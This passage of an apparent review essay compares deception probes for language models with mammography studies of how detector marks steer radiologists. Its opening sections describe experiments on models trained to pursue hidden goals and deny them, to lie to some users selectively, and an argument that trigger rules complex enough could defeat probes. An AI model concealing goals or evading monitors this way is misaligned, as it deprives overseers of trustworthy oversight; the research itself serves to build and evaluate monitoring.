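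The 1% rate is optimistic too. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure performance, so the rate could be higher in a new setting. On BashArena, which has long episodes, a general question about unrequested actions produced too many false positives, so the researchers replaced it with one specifically about a hidden side task. A developer won't always know what to ask about. The researchers also warn that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

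### One probe for all deception, or one for each kind

The results so far concern fairly uniform kinds of misconduct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single probe can cover different kinds. It began with a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The language model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then the beginning of a simple factual statement. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. In a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the method had given AUROCs of at least 0.96 on several tests of deception.

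On ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the same recipe averaged only 0.689. Its scores ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, down to 0.374, on questions that put the model under pressure to deny facts it knew. The researchers wrote 57 other pairs of instructions. The best pair, which they chose on separate data, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set from those aimed at specific kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797.

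That last figure overstates the gain, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing how all the candidates had done. Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues selected the best probe on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance. And on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the original probe in 12 cases. But the designed probe ranked among the top three in only 8 cases, so a probe's label is only a rough guide to what it detects.

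The original probe also often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In another false flag, the model had to play a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the crashes of its 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model departs from its role, which here called for a lie. A reviewer who saw only the label "deception" would look for a false statement and find none.

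Probes trained and tested on the same set were almost perfect on nine of the ten sets, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. Gemma's activations therefore contain the relevant information, and the difficulty is finding a direction that also works on unfamiliar material, such as the long texts on which some of the Gemini probes did badly. A result cited by Jayabahu (2026) in *The Truth Was Never Gone* is more worrying for developers who keep updating a model. Taufeeque and colleagues found that further training on tasks with checkable answers reduced the average AUROC on unfamiliar domains to 0.376 across four models, although the training did not target the probe.

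Natarajan and colleagues recommend that each organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears most and build probes for those. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained one probe on many kinds of falsehood, and their results kept improving up to the full size of the dataset. The two studies used different methods, so their findings don't flatly contradict each other. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 simple facts and a linear probe on one layer of a small model, while the best FIBS probes combine information from several layers and many tokens of much larger models. With Kimi K3 as the agent, those probes reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear ones. The failure of a universal probe on Gemma may therefore partly reflect a narrow training set and a simple design. But even the FIBS probes target only false statements, not true statements used to mislead.

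### What the score measures

An AUROC below 0.5, such as the 0.374 above, means that in most pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, the probe scores the honest one as more deceptive. Jayabahu shows that a flaw in the probe's training data can produce this result, so it does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

In Jayabahu's experiment, the language model sees a secret value, either 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to recover the secret value, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. In conversations with rivals, the two always differ, so a probe that detects the answer the model should give will report the opposite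 of the secret value.

One version of Gemma-2-9B lied to every rival in the test. On those conversations, the probe's AUROC for the true value was 0.006, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly (0.994). A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, reached 1.000 for the true value on the same activations, which shows that they contained the information. Its training set was also about twice as large, which may account for some of the improvement. Because the prompt stated the secret value outright, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of the input.

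In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer who validated them only on honest conversations, which are much easier to collect, could not have told the good probe from the bad one. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the poor results in other studies.

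Some harmful behaviour may also leave nothing for a deception probe to find. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes detect an internal conflict, as when a model represents its behaviour as harmful while presenting it as helpful. A model that represents the same behaviour as right would have no such conflict. Haralambiev tested this on two altered versions of Mistral 7B that gave hostile answers to questions about losing weight at least 94% of the time. One was simply hostile, and the other first gave reasons why hostility would protect the user. The table shows how often a probe for harmful intent flagged each version and the original model, which was never hostile.

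| Layers of the model | Hostile, no reasons | Hostile, with reasons | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The version that gave reasons was about as hard to distinguish from the harmless original as the argument predicts. But a probe that flags a harmless model 33 to 83% of the time is unusable, and these percentages don't show how many hostile answers it would catch at a strict threshold. They support the idea that the two hostile versions differ internally, but they are little help in predicting how a well-calibrated probe would perform.

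Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the rule for when a model misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose output looks random to anyone without its key. The proof treats activations as something an outsider could compute from the input alone. But a model that behaves differently when the rule applies must compute whether it applies, and the result must appear somewhere in its activations before it answers. So the theorem limits what an outsider can predict from inputs, and it's doubtful that the limit extends to a probe with access to the model's internals.

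Hollinsworth and colleagues provide better evidence on the underlying worry. They tested probes on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. The probes had to tell these false denials from truthful denials of goals the model did not have, and the wording alone could not distinguish them. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers suspect this last model did not represent itself as having the goal when they asked. Once the conversation included an example of its hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

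Another of the eight models had been trained to steer business customers towards one cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials to free users, which is no better than chance. The denials to free users may not have been lies, depending on whether a goal that is inactive in a conversation still counts as the model's goal. A reviewer should therefore treat a low score as evidence about that conversation, not about the model in general.

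The probes also had little advantage over a simpler check. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC across the eight versions was 0.913 for this check and 0.908 for one of their best probes.

### The same trial, with and without readers

Radiologists have run both kinds of test on images from one large American trial, the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial. *Assessing the stand-alone sensitivity of computer-aided detection with cancer cases* (2012) tested two commercial CAD systems on the mammograms of 161 women with cancer. On digital images, each system marked 119 of the cancers (74%), while the trial's original readers had detected 69 (43%). The systems averaged 2.6 and 2.1 false marks per case. The comparison with the readers therefore favors the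 software, because a radiologist who recalled women as freely as the software marks them would also catch more cancers. Still, each system marked at least 50 cancers that the readers had missed, so the software seems to have a lot of room to help.

*Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) then tested the same two products with radiologists, on sets of 300 cases from the trial, half of them with cancer. Fourteen radiologists used one product and 15 used the other. In both groups the average AUROC was 0.71 without the software and 0.72 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the software's marks.

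A test of the detector alone can rule a product out and set an upper limit on its benefit, because the software can't alert anyone to a cancer it doesn't mark. But only an experiment with people can measure the share of correct marks they act on, and none of the probe tests described here included a human reviewer.

Most of the probe tests also don't measure how often the detector catches what a reviewer would miss. They measure sensitivity over all harmful transcripts, including those that any reader would recognise as harmful. Burhenne at least started from cancers that readers had overlooked. The equivalent for probes would be a set of transcripts that reviewers had passed as harmless but that later proved harmful. The hidden-goal tests come closest, because their transcripts contain no sign of the goal for a reviewer to find. For the same reason, a reviewer could not confirm such a flag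 by reading the transcript.

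## Experiments in which radiologists read with right and wrong flags

In a reader study, several people judge the same medical images with and without an aid. The researchers know from biopsies or later screenings which patients had cancer, so they can count the errors made with and without the aid. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a large British example. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, read the mammograms of 180 women twice, once with CAD and once without. At least a week passed between the two readings of each set of cases. This gap, called a washout period, was meant to keep readers from relying on their memory of the cases. Each reader did the aided and unaided readings in random order, so that the effects of practice or boredom would not be mistaken for an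 effect of the software.

Such experiments need many cases and many readers, because readers are inconsistent. In about 28% of the comparisons in the British trial, a reader's decision about whether to recall a woman was different with CAD than without it. The marks may explain some of these changes, but experts also change their minds when they see the same image twice under the same conditions.

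Researchers also have to enrich the set with cancers. At the screening rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 women, each reader would have to read 12,000 mammograms to see the 60 cancers in the British trial. But enrichment changes how people read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. The three radiologists in the experiment, reading without AI, recalled 81% and 33%. Part of the difference may be due to their having no earlier mammograms for comparison, but the researchers suspect that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. Absolute error rates in a reader study are therefore a poor guide to error rates in a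 clinic. The difference between aided and unaided reading is more informative, since both are measured on the same enriched set.

In the British trial, CAD had no statistically significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as the prescribing experiment showed, so researchers also have to group the cases by what the software did.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

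Only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers lacked a correct mark, too few for this purpose. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and put none on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks, and they recalled 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

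| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap is largest for cancers without any marks, where readers with the software did less than half as well as readers without it. Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Without these six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the software and 54% without it.

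The missing marks probably don't explain the whole gap. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group without the software recalled more women of every type, including healthy women. In signal detection terms, readers with the software needed about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more evidence to recall a woman in four of the five rows. For unmarked cancers the difference was 0.7, or 0.5 without the invisible cancers. So much of the drop could reflect a general reluctance to recall, with only the rest specific to cancers without marks.

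An American experiment compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, rather than different groups. HealthDay reports that each of the 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways. When the software left a visible lesion unmarked, they were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software, according to Patient Care Online.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two reasons for such an effect. Readers may search less carefully when they see no marks, or they may dismiss something ambiguous because it has no mark. In the second case, they would be using CAD for a judgement it was not designed to make. Their earlier experience may also have encouraged them to trust it. In each 60-case set of the British trial, only one or two cancers had no marks, compared with nine in the new set, and nobody told the readers about the change. The ten of the 20 readers who filled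 in a questionnaire afterwards were apparently poor at noticing that the software had become worse. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

### More false marks, and better readers

False marks can also make readers miss cancers elsewhere in the image. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng 2001) tested this by varying the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists read 120 cases containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, once without marks and once with each of four sets of marks. The sets covered 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and included 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists performed significantly better with the most accurate marks than without marks. As the marks became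 less accurate, the radiologists' performance fell and they missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, studied one reader who reported only what he found outside the marks. He detected 76% of the abnormalities when the images had no marks, but only 43 to 60% of the unmarked ones when other areas were marked. The comparison may be unfair, because abnormalities that software fails to mark tend to be harder to see. But that does not so easily explain why his detection in unmarked areas also fell when the rate of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. False marks may use up attention that the reader needs for the rest of the image, a possibility that psychologists have studied with lay people searching simpler images.

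Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that CAD helped weaker readers with easier cancers but hindered the best readers on difficult ones. They scored each reader's ability as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who makes no errors. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers recalled 40% of the 15 difficult cancers unaided and 14.5 percentage points fewer with CAD.

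CAD did not help the best readers with difficult cancers because it missed most of them too. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. The software's errors therefore overlapped with the readers' errors, the opposite of what Doi wanted from a second opinion.

But the 14.5-point loss among the best readers amounts to only 13 of about 90 decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines between the groups after looking at the results. And they picked the best readers by their unaided scores, so some of the six were probably lucky in the unaided session and would have done worse the next time anyway. They think this had little influence because overall ability was only weakly related to unaided sensitivity, but that reduces the problem without removing it.

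Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, reduced the risk by measuring readers' ability over both sessions combined. They also recorded the spot each reader marked as suspicious. A correct CAD mark made readers more likely to detect a cancer and recall the woman, especially when the reader was less accurate and the cancer was subtle. Readers were less likely to detect cancers that CAD had left unmarked, and more likely to mistake a harmless feature for cancer when CAD had marked it. The marks therefore influenced readers, even though the average effect in the trial was close to zero.

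In this analysis, readers marked a harmless spot and overlooked the tumour in about 13.5% of their decisions to recall a woman with cancer. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without. All of these decisions would count as successes in a study that measured only recalls. A reviewer who confirms a flag on a harmful transcript because of the wrong passage would likewise count as correct.

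### When readers became less suspicious of false flags

The software in these experiments dates from around 2000. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues repeated the test with modern AI and tracked readers' eyes. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read the same ones with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had falsely flagged, so it was wrong in 28 cases, far more than in practice.

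The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI had missed, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the healthy women it had falsely flagged. The rise in specificity is odd, because readers who gave the AI too much weight should have recalled more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, but only two did when the image had three false AI marks.

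Readers may check marks quickly and dismiss false ones well, which is roughly how Taib and colleagues interpret the result in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But this doesn't explain why readers would dismiss more suspicions than they did without marks. The scores next to the marks may have reassured them. The AI marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, and the three marks in the example scored 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company and counted an examination as positive only if it scored 40 or more. All three "false flags" in the example score below that threshold, so by that standard they amount to advice not to recall.

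Every reader used the AI second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of repeating the test. In the first round, the readers recalled 79% of these 14 healthy women, a very high rate even for difficult cases. They may have been more cautious about recalling women the second time, whatever the AI displayed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examines declining detection in earlier experiments with enriched case sets, so changes over time are a known concern in this kind of research.

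By a rough calculation, a general reluctance to recall could explain 20 of the 32 percentage points by which the readers' sensitivity fell for cancers the AI missed. Recalls of falsely flagged women dropped from 79% to 61%, which corresponds to a cutoff about half a standard deviation higher. The same change would have lowered sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%, but it fell to 39%. The remaining 12 points would be specific to those cancers. This split is only approximate because the calculation treats medians as if they were averages over one pool of decisions.

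Al-Bazzaz and colleagues observed a similar reluctance in a study that also put the AI round second. With AI, the radiologists changed their minds from "suspicious" to "not suspicious" 168 times and in the other direction only 6 times. A third of the 168 changes were wrong, because the woman had cancer. After discussion between the radiologists, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists were most likely to drop their suspicion of subtle signs, such as distorted or asymmetrical tissue, and rarely dropped it for findings they had considered highly suspicious.

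The researchers distinguish two effects that are both called automation bias. Readers may shift towards the machine's overall rate of flagging, which reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other. Or they may follow the machine's specific mistakes, which increases both. The first effect seems to have dominated in this experiment. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer healthy women in the enriched set than the radiologists did, and the radiologists' decisions moved towards the AI's. A developer could use this effect deliberately, for example to make several reviewers apply a similar standard, but it is harmful if the detector's threshold was chosen for a different purpose.

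The British trial, which randomised the order of the rounds, suggests that order alone did not produce all of these results. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without CAD tended to lean further towards not recalling her when they used CAD. But this evidence is weak, because a reader who was unsure about a healthy woman once will often be less worried the next time, with or without marks. An experiment with modern AI and a random order would settle the question better than more analysis of the existing data.

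The eye movements help only a little in choosing between these explanations. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on fewer spots per second with AI than without it (0.44 compared with 0.47), which Taib and colleagues take as a sign of reduced search effort. Each pause was also slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but the published accounts differ on whether this happened on missed cancers or on false flags. These are changes of 4 to 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Perhaps many readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected the readers in their study had done.

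Looking at less of the image isn't necessarily harmful either. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher average AUROC with AI than without. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient as long as the AI marks the right places. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, radiologists instead looked at more of the lungs with the aid, so the effect probably depends on the display and the task.

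### Readers who follow a false flag

Radiologists sometimes recall healthy women because of false marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* used a nearly realistic case set, in which eight readers worked through 10,096 mammograms from ordinary screening. To get used to dismissing marks, they had trained for two months on sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%. The researchers analysed the decisions on the 315 women who had cancer then or developed it later, and on a random sample of 861 healthy women. The software had marked about 64% of the mammograms in each group.

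The readers recalled 7% of the healthy women with a mark and 2% of those without. The software used larger marks for more suspicious areas, and readers recalled a higher share of women with larger marks. They recalled 10% of healthy women whose largest mark was a large one for a mass, and 5% of those whose largest was a small one for a mass. Among women with a correctly marked mass, they recalled 94% when the mark was large and 71% when it was small.

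These differences do not show that the marks *caused* the recalls, because the software marks areas that look suspicious, and readers would have found many of them suspicious anyway. The 5-point difference among healthy women is therefore probably an upper limit on the effect of the marks. The same objection applies to the women with cancer. Readers recalled 82% of those whose tumour was marked and 15% of those whose tumour wasn't, but many of the unmarked cancers were found years later and may not have been visible at the time.

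A small experiment outside mammography gives clearer evidence that readers follow false flags, and links this to inexperience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated a scan as completely unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely flagged something. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only about three readers, so one or two unusually trusting people could have produced much of this pattern.

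The most widely cited experiment on wrong AI advice also compared levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks and what should happen next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

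| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other two groups did. Lead author Thomas Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he was surprised that even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, were affected.

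The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but doesn't include unaided reading, so it shows how strongly the ratings followed the suggestions but not how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer or a needless recall, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. In addition, the system suggested a complete assessment, whereas CAD only marks a place. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments like this one as hypotheses for further research.

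### Heatmaps and wrong advice

An explanation might help a reader recognise wrong advice, or it might make that advice more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan that tested this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with its recommendation, and then with both the recommendation and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

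Without the heatmap, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they decided first and then saw it, they changed a correct decision to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). With the heatmap, the counts were 32 and 31 readings, about half as many.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output therefore gave the radiologists almost no extra protection, although researchers, including Pesapane's team, often recommend it. In this experiment, radiologists abandoned a correct first opinion about as often as they adopted a wrong one when they saw the AI's output from the start. Recording an independent first opinion is still useful because a supervisor can compare it with the final decision and see how often the AI changed someone's mind.

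In practice, heatmaps may not halve how often radiologists follow wrong advice. The heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each case twice and had perhaps learned to distrust the AI. The team's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, also puts the reduction in the odds of following wrong advice at 44%, compared with the 62% implied by the raw counts for advice shown first.

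A more fundamental problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the recommendation after the AI had analysed the image. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it would often have contradicted the altered recommendation, for example by highlighting nothing in a breast that the AI supposedly found suspicious. A real error usually comes with an explanation that fits it, because the same faulty analysis produces both. Radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could also see a heatmap, and they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. An activation verbaliser that misread a model's activations would likewise produce a description consistent with its mistake. The halved rates from Milan are therefore weak support for giving reviewers such descriptions as a safeguard.

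Experience again made some difference. Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendations they saw first in 25 of 60 readings (42%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30%). This is a small difference between two pairs of people. Years of practice are also an imperfect measure of skill at a particular task. Hall (2026), *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study in which the general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the breast specialists 11, yet the generalists needed AI to reach the specialists' level of cancer detection.

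*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they had changed the BI-RADS category, they cited findings they had overlooked about as often as trusting the AI more than themselves. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Such added confidence can do harm if it discourages a radiologist from asking a colleague for a second opinion.

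### Correct flags that readers dismiss

In other experiments, radiologists relied too little on the machine. In a study by Nishikawa and colleagues, for example, they ignored 71% of the correct marks. An earlier report in Diagnostic Imaging on Nishikawa's work partly explains why. A screening mammogram shows each breast from two angles, and the radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible from both angles but the software had marked it on only one. They apparently took the inconsistency as a sign of a false mark. With CAD, their sensitivity rose only from 58% to 64%, and their recall rate rose by about the same proportion.

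Brady and colleagues use the term "algorithmic aversion" for the tendency to reject information from a machine. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of it in their experiment with chest X-rays, where radiologists on average gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgement as independent evidence.

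The results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues can be read the same way, although they present them as automation bias. Of the 758 decisions, the radiologists got 562 right without AI and 610 right with it, while the AI alone would have got 625 right. The radiologists often changed their minds, but they would have made fewer errors by copying the AI every time. This comparison is crude because it counts all errors equally. A missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, and the radiologists with AI caught 23 more cancers than the AI did alone. Still, the data show over-reliance in some cases and under-use in others.

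With older software, readers overlooked unmarked cancers and dismissed correct marks for the same sensible reason, which was that a missing mark was more informative than a mark. Alberdi and colleagues make this point about their own readers. A reader who has learned this from the detector's usual performance will dismiss most marks and relax when there are none. That reader cannot tell which cases are exceptions, and so will be wrong whenever the software marks a subtle cancer or misses an obvious one.

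Radiologists may dismiss fewer correct marks if they see marks only on request. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes an experiment in which marks stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked on a suspicious area. Radiologists detected 91% of the cancers with hidden marks, compared with 84% when the marks were always visible. Since they clicked only on areas they already suspected, they saw fewer false marks and had less reason to distrust the rest. But hidden marks can't alert radiologists to areas they overlook.

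### Which error is larger

In the experiments, the detector's misses affected experienced breast readers more than its false flags on healthy women did. In the studies by Alberdi and Taib and their colleagues, readers' detection rates for cancers the software missed were 25 and 32 percentage points lower when they used it, but they did not recall more of the women it falsely flagged. Even if the order of the rounds or differences between groups caused half of those drops, the effect of the misses would still be larger.

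Following false flags becomes a serious problem under other conditions, most clearly when readers are inexperienced, as in the aneurysm experiment, or when a machine gives a complete verdict after a run of correct ones, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A person who reviews flagged AI transcripts may well be in a similar position, with little training and a label such as "deception" to judge. This is an inference, because the experiments tested only readers of medical images.

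The comparison also changes if one counts errors instead of rates. Suppose software leaves one of the 5 cancers among 1,000 women unmarked, and this lowers the chance that a reader detects it by 25 percentage points. Readers would then miss an additional 0.25 cancers per 1,000 women on average. Older software would also mark about 640 of the healthy women. If those marks led readers to recall an extra 1% of them, there would be about 6 needless recalls, or about 25 for every additional missed cancer. Alberdi and colleagues had only 12 marked healthy cases in their set, far too few to reveal an effect of 1%.

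## Laboratory search experiments on how flags steer attention

The experiments with radiologists don't settle whether readers miss unmarked cancers because they search less or because they see the cancer and dismiss it. To find out, researchers need to vary one thing at a time, such as how rare cancers are, how accurate the marks are or when the marks appear. That requires reading more images than radiologists have time for, especially when cancers are rare.

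Psychologists therefore recruit lay people, often students, and simplify the task. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted a picture of a tumour into normal mammograms and trained people to recognise it. The tumour could be anywhere in the breast, but someone looking straight at it could always make it out. Other experimenters replace the mammogram with a screen of letters and ask people to find a T among Ls. They assume that lay people and radiologists search images in the same basic way, although radiologists know far more about what they are looking for.

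### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. With the simulated mammograms, Kunar and colleagues found that people missed 0.7% of tumours at a prevalence of 50% and 10.2% at 2%. Some misses happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. At 2% prevalence, participants at first missed 18.5% of tumours, but 10.2% once they could correct their last answer.

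Wolfe and Van Wert attribute the rest to two changes. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before saying a target is present. Eye tracking supports the first, since most misses at low prevalence occur because people stop before their eyes reach the target. The second would also reduce false alarms, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes this as the usual pattern. By Bayes' rule, people should demand more evidence for something rare, so not every additional miss is an error of judgement. Stopping early is harder to defend when a miss has serious consequences.

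The evidence from experts is mixed. Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer to a screening service's ordinary work over six months. The readers missed 30% of them, a larger share than when cancers were common. But when Gur and colleagues varied how common abnormalities were in a set of medical images, the readers' AUROC hardly changed. The two results are compatible if rarity mainly makes experts more reluctant to report a finding, because the AUROC doesn't depend on where readers set their cutoff.

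The effect also holds for each kind of target separately. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

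For someone who reads only flagged AI transcripts, the relevant prevalence is the share of flags that are correct. If the prevalence effect carries over from images to text, which is an inference, a detector with many false flags would make its true flags easier to miss. Even if many flags were correct, reviewers might still miss a kind of misconduct that was rare among them.

### Adding marks to a search for rare targets

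In their next experiment, Kunar and colleagues marked some images with red boxes. Another 24 people each read 5,000 images, 100 of which had a tumour. The box surrounded the tumour in 60 of these images, was in the wrong place in 20 and was absent from 20. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Participants missed 5.6% of the correctly marked tumours, 14.8% of those in images with a misplaced box and 25.8% of those in images with no box.

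Weighted by how often each case occurred, the miss rate with boxes was 11.5%, no better than the 10.2% in the earlier group that had none. The comparison is rough because the groups were different people and the later group read five times as many rare-target images. Still, the harm the boxes did on tumours they left unmarked seems to have cancelled out their help on the others.

The boxes had a different effect when people searched for a variety of masses instead of one known tumour. A group working without boxes missed 20% of rare cancers. A different group, working with boxes, missed 3% of the cancers that were correctly marked, 24% of those where the box was in the wrong place and 16% of those in images without a box. But the group with boxes also raised more false alarms, in 32% of healthy images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% for the group without boxes.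 The boxes apparently made people more willing to report a mass, even in images that had no box.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, compared common and rare targets in an artificial task modelled on breast screening. Marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, especially when targets were rare. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe suggests one reason. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) report in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people in that experiment looked at less of the display when it contained marks, and missed more targets when a mark was in the wrong place.

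### Why people miss what the marks miss

A conspicuous mark may capture attention automatically, as a flashing light does. People may stop searching once they have checked the marked spot. They may demand less evidence for something marked and more for something unmarked. Or they may learn from experience that the marks are usually right and come to rely on them. Several of these can operate together. For example, someone who trusts the marks has a reason to stop searching early.

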